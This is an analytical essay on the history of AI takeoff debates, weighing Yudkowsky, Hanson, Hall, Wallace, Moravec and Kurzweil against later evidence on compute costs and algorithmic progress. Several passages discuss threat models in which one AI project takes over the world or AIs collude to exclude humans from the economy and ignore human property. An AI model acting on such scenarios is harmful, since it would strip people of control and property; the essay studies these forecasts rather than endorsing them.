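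Hall was persuaded by the example of science. A single scientist has limited memory, grows old and can get stuck on a wrong idea, but a scientific community includes people with different assumptions, so someone like Alfred Wegener can propose continental drift against the accepted view in his field. Hall saw no upper limit to what such a community could learn in the long run. He concluded that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before self-improvement could feed on itself without limit. He therefore expected takeoff to be slower than people feared.

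He also had practical reasons. He estimated that in 2007 only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that each could match only one ordinary person. He noted that people take about a decade to become expert in a field, and he expected early AI software to be incomplete and full of bugs.

Hall's argument leaves open where the scientific community would be, and he didn't compare a lone AI with the wider economy. He wrote that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the scientific community. A company with enough computers could run a thousand artificial scientists in one building, and the takeoff would then be as local as Yudkowsky expected. Copying one AI a thousand times might not work, because the copies would share the same blind spots and Hall's case depends on scientists with different ones. A single project would also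 need variety among its AIs, but it might be able to create that itself.

### Wallace and the F-22

Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, rejected the idea of a "human level" altogether, asking whether the F-22, an American fighter jet, has bird-level flight. It flies much faster than any bird, but birds also find their own fuel, maintain themselves and make more birds, and an F-22 depends on people for all of this. No known law of physics rules out an aircraft that could do these things, but professional engineers have no practical reason to build one. Wallace thought that if anyone ever did, hobbyists would do it for "the coolness factor", long after it had stopped mattering.

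In the same way, he argued, intelligence has a complicated shape and no single level. Computers already beat people at arithmetic by an enormous factor and were hopeless at almost everything else. In programmer's notation, he wrote intelligence as *intelligence(program, job)*, which scores a program at a particular job, rather than *intelligence(program)*, which would give it one overall score. An AI asked to design a better AI, without being told what job it should do, would have no reason to prefer one string of bits to another, because "better" only has meaning relative to a job. Jobs come from the real world, which people run, so he concluded that people have to stay in the loop.

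Wallace concluded from this that AI would be an extension of the human mind, and that developers would have to understand it to keep improving it. They could use "black box" methods, whose inner workings nobody understands, only inside isolated modules. Each step in AI's evolution would have to make it more useful to people. He considered the question of whether AI would be Friendly irrelevant.

Wallace's notation is a useful correction to Yudkowsky's single scale from amoeba to Einstein, but it doesn't show that people would stay in the loop. Someone could assign an AI the job "write a program that does better on these thousand tests" once, and the AI could then set itself smaller jobs for years. It may also turn out cheaper to build one program that learns many jobs than to build many separate programs, which would give engineers the practical reason that Wallace thought they lacked. His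 claim about black boxes is a prediction about engineers' habits, and the large neural networks of the 2020s tested it directly.

The jet is more convincing as an example of dependence. An AI could think better than its makers and still need them for electricity, chips and repairs. That dependence wouldn't stop the AI from improving its own code, but it would slow a takeoff once further progress needed new hardware.

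### Incompatible minds and compounding gains

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer to the sharing argument on 3 December 2008, in his debate with Hanson. He first described Hanson's scenario as he understood it, with many specialised AIs trading knowledge and skills while the whole economy speeds up, and warned that he might be misrepresenting it.

He doubted that AIs would be so specialised. A human skill such as biological research draws on the whole mind, so an AI that could do it well could probably learn many other jobs. He compared a human-like AI limited to one job to an economy that could manufacture toasters but not light bulbs. He was answering Hanson, but the point applies equally to Wallace's separate tools.

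Yudkowsky also thought the AIs would have little to trade. Programmers in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but they couldn't buy an understanding of chess and plug it into a new program. Two AIs that saw the same apple would each form their own concept of it, in effect in different languages, even if they ran the same code. Sharing concepts would be harder between AIs with different designs, and sharing improvements to the code itself would be harder still. An AI that could understand and install another's algorithms could already do AI theory, and by then he expected the fast part of the takeoff to have begun. So an AI's improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would stay with that AI.

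Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs did share with one another, people would be left out, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Humanity would be like a country in which no one could invest. Economists point out that trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything. Yudkowsky replied that this fails when the weaker side's work is worth less than the effort of dealing with it. An AI thinking thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining a task and then wait even longer for an answer that was probably wrong.

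Hanson answered three days later that nearly every new technology starts with many different designs and then settles on a standard. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail were once serious contenders. Academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible because they were rewarded for papers, but companies with customers would try much harder to do so. He separated an AI's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many small things it knows, and thought that content mattered more. He therefore liked Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer a vast store of common-sense knowledge. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design.

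If architecture mattered more, one project might get far ahead by finding a string of deep insights. But twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it only a million-fold, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He expected AIs to respect human property because they would need the same legal institutions to keep peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to exclude humans from the system. They did not settle whether AIs would respect human property, which is a separate question from whether growth is shared. In Hanson's economy, people could be owners even if none were needed as workers, which is much less participation than Wallace had in mind.

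Yudkowsky generalised about sharing from experimental AI projects, which had little in common, and Hanson from commercial software, where compatibility is profitable. Neither kind of software was a good sample of an AI industry that didn't yet exist.

The argument was still going on the list two years later. Atkins (2010), in *Hard Takeoff*, was sceptical of a fast takeoff, but one of her points helps the other side. If an AI stores what it learns the way a brain does, spread across connections unique to it, nobody can efficiently move a single lesson to a different AI. They can only copy the whole system. A project could then teach one AI and run a million copies, while its rivals got nothing unless they obtained all of it. This could be the enormous internal advantage that Hanson asked for in 2006, though an incomplete one, because copies that went on to learn different things would have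 the same trouble pooling their lessons.

### Predictions that events can check

- *Hanson*: Commercial AI developers converge on common standards and share content, so no project gets vastly ahead. Human-level AI requires a large inheritance of human knowledge in usable form as well as a good architecture. By about 2074, on the timetable of the 2004 essay, the world economy is doubling every week or two, after a transition that takes several years and shows up in growth statistics.
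- *Hall*: Early human-level AIs are "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". No runaway self-improvement begins until there is a community of AIs that can work as research scientists. A lone AI that took off without one would refute him.
- *Wallace*: The most advanced AI never has the full range of human abilities, because no practical project needs it. Developers confine black-box methods to isolated modules, and people continue to supply the jobs.
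- *Yudkowsky*: AIs with different designs do not trade what they have learned or their improvements to their own code. Programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, though he would count that as a partial miss. What his view ruled out was an AI that they pushed past the cleverest humans and that still went on improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion.

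## The case for a gradual transition on a timetable, and how its dates have fared

Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec based their case for a gradual transition on dates, whereas Hanson, Hall and Wallace doubted that one program could outgrow the world without relying on a timetable for that doubt. Kurzweil and Moravec pointed out that the amount of calculation a dollar buys had grown exponentially for about a century, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and they expected it to keep growing. If it did, anyone who could estimate how much calculation a brain does could work out when a cheap computer would match it. They expected AI to improve over decades and people to merge gradually with their machines. John Smart, whose foundation organised the conference where Vinge defined soft and hard takeoff, argued more broadly that the universe itself tends toward denser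 and more efficient computing.

Vinge counted Kurzweil and Moravec as believers in a soft takeoff, and in the same slides he suggested ways to try to bring one about. He favoured intelligence amplification, which means using computers or biology to make people smarter. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the Singularity, and it might let humans keep up as events approached a runaway. He also passed on an objection from his friend Mike Gannis that human brains carry millions of years of "bloody baggage", so a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive than an amplified person.

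### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, one of the best understood pieces of nervous tissue. It sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to compute one such signal, so a computer would match the retina at

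100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. At the same rate, it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This assumes that the rest of the brain resembles the retina and that programmers can find equally efficient substitutes for it. Moravec acknowledged that his figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, probably too few to simulate one, but he had in mind programs that each replace a thousand neurons. He checked the figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec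 had no independent measure of that fraction, so the check shows little more than that his estimate isn't absurd.

Moravec expected AI to arrive along with the hardware because robot vision had improved as computers became more powerful. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track more complex patches of grey at 10 and follow roads at 100. Programs that read printed text had improved in the same way. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) claimed more generally that the growth of computing power determines how fast intelligent machines develop.

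The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS. He didn't expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so he focused on when $1,000 would buy enough computing, which he put in the 2020s. In August 2005 Kurzweil told *Forbes*, as excerpted in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), that IBM's Blue Gene/L was running at 100 trillion calculations a second, which equals Moravec's target. Nobody had software that could turn it into a human-level AI.

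One of Moravec's side remarks has held up very well. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large sets of training examples. The manufacturer would then copy the resulting settings into any number of cheaper machines. Developers of neural networks now do much the same when they train a model once on a huge cluster and run copies of it on far fewer chips.

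### How Kurzweil got to 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that a computer would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce what the brain does, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Reproducing the detailed behaviour of every neuron would take 10¹⁹. His forecasts build on the lower number:

- *Early 2010s*: Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
- *2018*: $1,000 buys 10¹³ bits of memory, which he took to be the brain's working capacity. (He assumed that a person knows about ten million patterns and facts, at a million bits each.)
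- *2025*: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet could bring this forward to about 2020.
- *About 2030*: The software is ready, roughly a decade after the hardware. Elsewhere he gives the end of the 2020s for a computer that passes the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation.
- *2045*: The Singularity.

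He derived the last date from total computing power. He estimated that ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, total 10²⁶. By the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend a billion times that amount, $1 trillion, on computing each year. Each year's new machines would then roughly match the computing power of all human brains. He didn't call this the Singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence enough. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, giving each year's new machines a billion times the power of all human brains.

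Kurzweil's figure of a billion seems arbitrary. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, makes this objection in its reconstruction *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and asks why matching all of humanity in the 2030s would not be disruptive enough. It also notes that Kurzweil compares all living brains with only the computers produced in one year, when he should count every computer available that year. That matters less, since computers last only a few years. The larger problem is that 2045 marks a quantity of hardware. Kurzweil's Singularity is "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and he expected civilisation to remain human afterwards. The Singularity in Vinge's sense could come well before or well after 2045.

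Kurzweil has kept his dates fairly stable. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he already gave 2020 for the hardware and about 2030 for the software. In *The Singularity*, an undated Edge interview, he put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, twice his later figure, and expected hardware to match it in about twenty years. Many AI forecasters have pushed their dates back as those dates approached, which makes their forecasts impossible to prove wrong.

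### What $1,000 bought in 2025

Supercomputers met Kurzweil's first deadline when Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in November 2011. Checking the forecasts for a $1,000 machine takes more arithmetic.

The GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $1,999, is a fair test. Nvidia rates it at about 105 trillion calculations per second at 32-bit precision, the usual precision for graphics. AI can often use much less precise numbers, and for that Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion calculations per second at 4-bit precision. That figure is on the high side because it includes multiplications the chip skips when one of the numbers is zero. A dollar was worth more when the two forecasters were writing, so the comparison below converts the card's price into dollars of their time.

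| | Moravec, 1998 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second to match a brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| When $1,000 should buy them | 2020s | 2025, or about 2020 with shortcuts |
| Price of the card in dollars of that year | about $1,000 | about $1,230 |
| 32-bit calculations per second for $1,000 | about 10¹⁴ | 8.5 × 10¹³ |
| 4-bit calculations per second for $1,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |

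Moravec's forecast for processing speed was right, at almost exactly the price he predicted. The card needs a computer around it, and many buyers paid more than the list price, but neither changes the order of magnitude of the cost. His forecast was less accurate on memory, since he thought a brain-scale computer needed 100 million megabytes and the card has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

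Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025 was partly right. In 2025, $1,000 bought a little over a quarter of that at 4-bit precision and less than 1% of it at 32-bit. He credited the personal computers of 2005 with just over 10⁹ calculations per second, so his forecast required about 23 doublings in 20 years, or one every ten months. The actual doubling time was about eleven months at 4-bit precision and about fifteen at 32-bit. At those rates, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2027 at 4-bit precision and 2033 at 32-bit. But the 4-bit circuits are special-purpose hardware, which Kurzweil had expected to reach the target about eight years before 2025, so even the 2027 date would be about ten years late.

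Later dates in the timetable could slip by more than that, because Kurzweil expected the doublings to speed up. For $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, computing would have to double thirty times in about fourteen years, or once every five to six months. If it kept to its pace between 2005 and 2025, and if physics allowed it to go that far, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2058 on the 4-bit count and 2074 on the 32-bit one. These figures are rough because they compare ordinary personal computers with a graphics card, but they suggest that the hardware part of the 2045 forecast is less likely to hold than the near miss of 2025 implies.

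Moravec made a milder form of the same mistake. He noted that the doubling time had shrunk from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and he saw signs in his graph that it would shrink further. His date has held up because it didn't depend on that further shrinking.

### Software by way of the brain

Kurzweil knew that hardware would not be enough. He expected engineers to develop the software by working out how the brain works, region by region. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he thought working models of each region would follow soon after the data. AI Impacts notes that he gives no measure of how quickly this understanding turns into usable software, so the decade he allowed for it is mostly a guess.

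The most ambitious part of Kurzweil's plan was to scan the brain from inside. He expected that during the 2020s billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, recording nearby neurons and communicating with one another wirelessly. Tightly packed cells in the capillary walls keep most substances out of the brain, so he suggested that a robot might reach through with a very thin arm, scan from within the blood vessel, or break a hole and repair it on the way out. He called his timing conservative, but as of October 2026, with three years of the decade left, nobody has built such a robot.

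Kurzweil also expected computers to be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025, according to a timetable in Computerwoche, a German computer magazine. Nobody had done it by then. The AI systems that come closest to human breadth learned mainly from text and other things people have made, and their designers took only loose inspiration from the brain. Kurzweil could still turn out to be right about 2029, but it would be a partial success, because much of his reasoning for the date relied on a route that didn't lead there.

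Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with machines has fared similarly. The merger made his transition gradual and, to him, attractive, because it left no clear line between humans and AI. People now consult AI systems throughout the working day, but his scenario put the machines inside the body and brain, and few people have such machines.

### How often Kurzweil has been right

The best-known count of Kurzweil's successes and failures covers his predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the text into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Both groups found slightly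 more than a tenth impossible to decide.

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. He also offered a version of the count with 102 correct out of 108. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he gave the 86% figure in 2010 and that some independent estimates are much lower. One reviewer checked a list of predictions on Wikipedia, which an admirer had cited to support the 86%, and could credit him with only 7%.

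Such a wide range shows how much the results depend on the scoring rules. Dividing the text into predictions differently changes the total. If three predictions depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, a strict scorer records four failures and a lenient one records one. The 1999 book predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel while local roads remain conventional. An assessor who commented on Armstrong's results had marked the first half false and the second half true, but wondered whether the second deserved any credit. Scores also depend on how assessors read words such as "common", which another commenter thought Kurzweil applied to a technology once it was on sale, whatever the price and however few people owned it.

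None of these counts has a proper baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific, but he admitted in the comments that he had no decent way to calculate what chance would be. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, later called the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's assessment of them very inaccurate. That seems fair. Kurzweil gave his predictions twice the score that others gave them, which makes him a poor judge of how confident to be about 2045.

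Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, were less accurate. Armstrong divided the 2019 chapter into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were rated true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (figures are rounded). Many of the misses involved virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to fool people about who was in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

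After 2019 had passed, a commenter on the 2009 scores pointed out that Kurzweil tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change. Computers still used silicon, and ones made from carbon nanotubes were still far off. He did better on software. Speech recognition, live captions, everyday machine translation and the wide use of neural networks had all come true, several of them only in the last few years before 2019, and the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. This fits poorly with his general argument, which treats hardware progress as something anyone can read off a graph and expects software to follow.

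### Other people's dates

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. He said only that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived outside it, so an arrival in 2035 would not make him badly wrong. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), written in 1997, set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which runs to about 2033. Neither forecast has been tested yet.

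Vinge also considered how the Singularity might fail to happen. In one scenario from his 2005 slides, software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each further gain requires multiplying the hardware again. He imagined programmers thousands of years from now digging through layers of old code. The symptoms of this scenario would include failing software projects and weak demand for faster computers. The second symptom is absent in 2026.

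Some doubters thought that everyone's dates were far too early. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, responded to Kurzweil's book in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He accepted that the laws of physics allow superintelligent AI and uploaded minds, but doubted that they were near, "where 'near' means before 2045, or even 2300". If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, with some chance of a surprise.

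His main reason came from his own field, theoretical computer science. Researchers there can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that has to be answered first. He thought AI had a great many unanswered questions of that kind. He had also worked in AI and saw exciting progress there, but he thought a field could be doing well without being on course to reach its ultimate goal in anyone's lifetime. He also disagreed with Kurzweil's view of progress as steady with occasional hiccups, seeing instead "a few fragile and improbable victories" that war or environmental collapse could undo.

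Aaronson also raised an objection that applied more to Vinge's idea than to Kurzweil's dates. He doubted that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. In the theory of computation, every machine above a fairly low threshold can simulate every other, so faster machines don't do a higher kind of computing. A mind that thought ten thousand times as fast as a human would be formidable, but humans could still follow its thinking if it were slowed down enough. This is a good argument about what humans could understand in principle, but it is much less reassuring in practice, since people would need ten thousand years to follow one year of that mind's work.

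Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He argued that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. He thought Moore's Law was useless for dating AI, because AI depends on research breakthroughs, which makes its date very hard to predict. In 1998 he had given a conditional estimate of five years. Ten years later he wouldn't commit to either an early or a late date, and his reason counts against Kurzweil's forecast as much as Aaronson's.

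Another commenter, Michael Vassar, found it odd to expect the work to take millennia. He could think of a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, but essentially none that had taken thousands of years. Aaronson's guess will remain untested until someone builds a human-level AI. Still, few professional AI forecasters would now put that after 2300.

### The view of 2029 from 2026

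Kurzweil has predicted two different achievements for 2029. One is an AI passing the Turing test, on which he made a public bet. The other, which *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, is an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". Recent forecasts differ greatly depending on which of these their milestone resembles.

In late July 2026, the forecasts on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a text-only Turing test, do well on common-sense language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. The criteria for a general AI system include a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. Kurzweil's date, which many AI researchers would have called absurdly early in 2005, falls between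 the two forecasts.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a more demanding definition, under which an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting tournament record) in 2047. Doing everything that any human can do is harder still, because it includes physical work. Kurzweil's date for his more ambitious claim is about two decades earlier than the experts' date.

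The experts' dates also deserve some suspicion. Armstrong and colleagues found that past predictions of when AI would arrive did not converge on a date, and that experts' predictions did not visibly differ from everyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

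## Whether progress came from new ideas, computing power or human knowledge

The speed of a takeoff depends partly on what AI needs in order to improve. If it needs a handful of new ideas, a program might find them overnight on the machines it already has. If it needs more computing power, someone has to build or rent more machines. If it needs human knowledge, the program has to absorb what civilisation took thousands of years to collect. Yudkowsky expected ideas to matter most, Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on computing power, and Hanson put most weight on accumulated knowledge. The AI systems of the 2020s needed all three, so it is still debatable who came closest.

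### A reader's scorecard for the 2008 debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn scored the two men on predictions for which the following fifteen years had produced strong evidence. 1a3orn drew the predictions from a single 700-page volume, which made cherry-picking harder, but skimmed parts of it and warned of possible omissions. Each point went to the man whose view made what happened less surprising. The volume runs from blog posts of 2008 through a live debate in 2011 to essays from 2013, so some of the scored statements were made several years after the mailing-list arguments.

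The evidence favors Yudkowsky most clearly on Cyc, a database of facts that Lenat's team entered by hand as links between symbols, such as "Bob" connected to "engineer" by "works as". In 2008 Hanson wrote that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that year by proposing to replace every English name in the database with a random string and see what the program could still do. He thought Cyc might still be able to count but had no knowledge of the real world. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Today's leading AI systems learned their facts from text and don't need Cyc's, so Hanson's expectation did not come true.

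Yudkowsky also did better on brain emulations. In 2008 Hanson thought they were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. Nobody has yet built either a human emulation or an AI with the full range of human abilities, so the forecast is still open, but AI is far ahead. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, and a wiring diagram alone is not a working emulation. 1a3orn counted the emulation forecast as only a small point for Yudkowsky because both men had been so unsure about dates.

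Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about computing power, the point 1a3orn thought mattered more. In 2011 Hanson wrote that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". The next year AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, set off the deep-learning boom. Neural networks were decades old, but AlexNet's developers ran theirs on graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network in a week. In 2013 Yudkowsky still expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" in an intelligence explosion.

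1a3orn added two points for Hanson about sharing between projects and concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. The result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how one weighs the topics.

Some readers thought this was too kind to Hanson. One argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need custom engineering for each skill, and that if he had been right, deep learning should hardly have worked at all. Another asked whether modern chips or modern papers would have helped the researchers of 2008 more, and thought the papers alone would have taken them a long way. That may be true, but much of the advice in those papers is to use more computing power. A later reviewer of the post suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue about how it turned out. That criticism is fair for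 several of the predictions, but not for those about Cyc or computing power.

### A human-level mind on a desktop computer

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about hardware on 2 December 2008, in a comment on one of Hanson's posts about manufacturing. He suspected that someone could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop of that year, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", and that a superintelligent designer could manage with substantially less. He had come to think that the brain's evolved design was not very clever, and that its slow neurons must make its methods terribly inefficient. He called his estimate rough, with "no real numbers behind it".

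Some numbers are available now. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A desktop from 1996 did about 10⁸ operations a second, so it would have needed

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds,

or about six billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. A 2008 desktop doing 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second would have needed about 32 million years. And GPT-4 fell well short of the full range of human abilities.

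This comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky was talking about running a mind, and most of the computing power goes into training one. A language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 14 billion operations to produce each word or piece of a word. The 2008 desktop could have produced about one a second, if the model fitted in its memory. The 1996 machine would have taken more than two minutes for each, and even a compressed copy of the model would have needed about a hundred times as much memory as the machine had. So a small chatbot could have run, slowly, on hardware that people owned in 2008. No model of that size has close to the full range of human abilities, but the example shows that running a finished program can take far less computing power than the training that produced it.

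Yudkowsky's view failed as a forecast of how people would reach advanced AI. In 2008, it implied that small groups with deep ideas and ordinary computers would take the lead, but companies with enormous computing clusters did. Because these companies need ever larger machines, there is also less of the idle hardware that the sudden jumps he described required.

A claim about the best possible design is harder to refute. Eighteen years without finding a method that needs little computing power don't prove that none exists, and a human child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that GPT-4 needed. In a later discussion that 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky blamed the reliance on huge computers on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than on any fundamental limit in computer science. He may be right, but he gave no deadline and no failure to find such a design could count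 against him, so this version of the claim can't be judged right or wrong.

### How much better software has contributed

Researchers measure progress in AI software by how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place all the models on one scale of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 2.65. They then related ability to compute with the equation

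*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how strongly ability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. The estimate of *k* came from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences in their ability should come from differences in compute. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A year of better software therefore raised ability as much as multiplying the compute by *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, which is about 6.

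By the same figures, ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, and about 0.3 of that would have come without any increase in compute. As a rough estimate, software therefore accounts for a little over half of the progress and extra compute for the rest. On that estimate, Moravec, who thought the growth of computing power set the pace, and Yudkowsky were each about half right.

The split is much less certain than it looks. *k* differs across the three LLaMA families, so the yearly saving could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold, and software's share of progress could be anywhere from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

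A study published that same month by MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, found much faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified the models that reached each score on an index of ten benchmarks with the least training compute, and measured how fast that compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median result was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

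| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Models at the frontier of ability, leaving out distilled ones |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | All training; a best guess from many studies |
| MIRI | 16- to 57-fold | Matching an ability that another model has already reached |

The middle row comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research group where Ho works.

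Much of the gap between the first and last rows comes from what they measure. Catching up with an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, because the second developer knows it can be done and can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. MIRI's figures include these advantages, along with improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or problem solver.

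MIRI's estimate also rests on little data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits the trend line for each score level to at most eight models, and sometimes to only two. The estimated yearly saving is about 30,000-fold at one level and 2-fold at the next level up. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. He also pointed out that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, move some of the computing from training to use. But he agreed that the usual earlier estimate of 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up progress. MIRI expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

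Similar estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. Three sources put progress at about 3-fold a year, but according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, two of them measure the cost of training, while the third measures the cost of running a model and mostly reflects distillation.

New ideas don't account for all of this progress either. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, in late 2024. Epoch AI doubts that the two designs differ enough to explain such a gain. Better data probably explains a good deal of it. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate artificial examples and spend billions of dollars on data. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), kept 97% of the larger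 model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Some of the gains counted as better algorithms are therefore closer to what Hanson called content.

### A few insights or thousands

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from human level, and that only one or two of them might be important. Hanson still thought most progress came from many small insights. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson's view, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Some readers replied that the main difference was a lot more compute.

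*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs in their data, about 10²³ operations, the researchers estimated that all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000. Most of this reduction came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

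This supports Yudkowsky on how few the big insights were, but not on how they would improve AI, because both work much better with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a change that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A researcher or an AI that tried such a change on a small machine could easily dismiss it.

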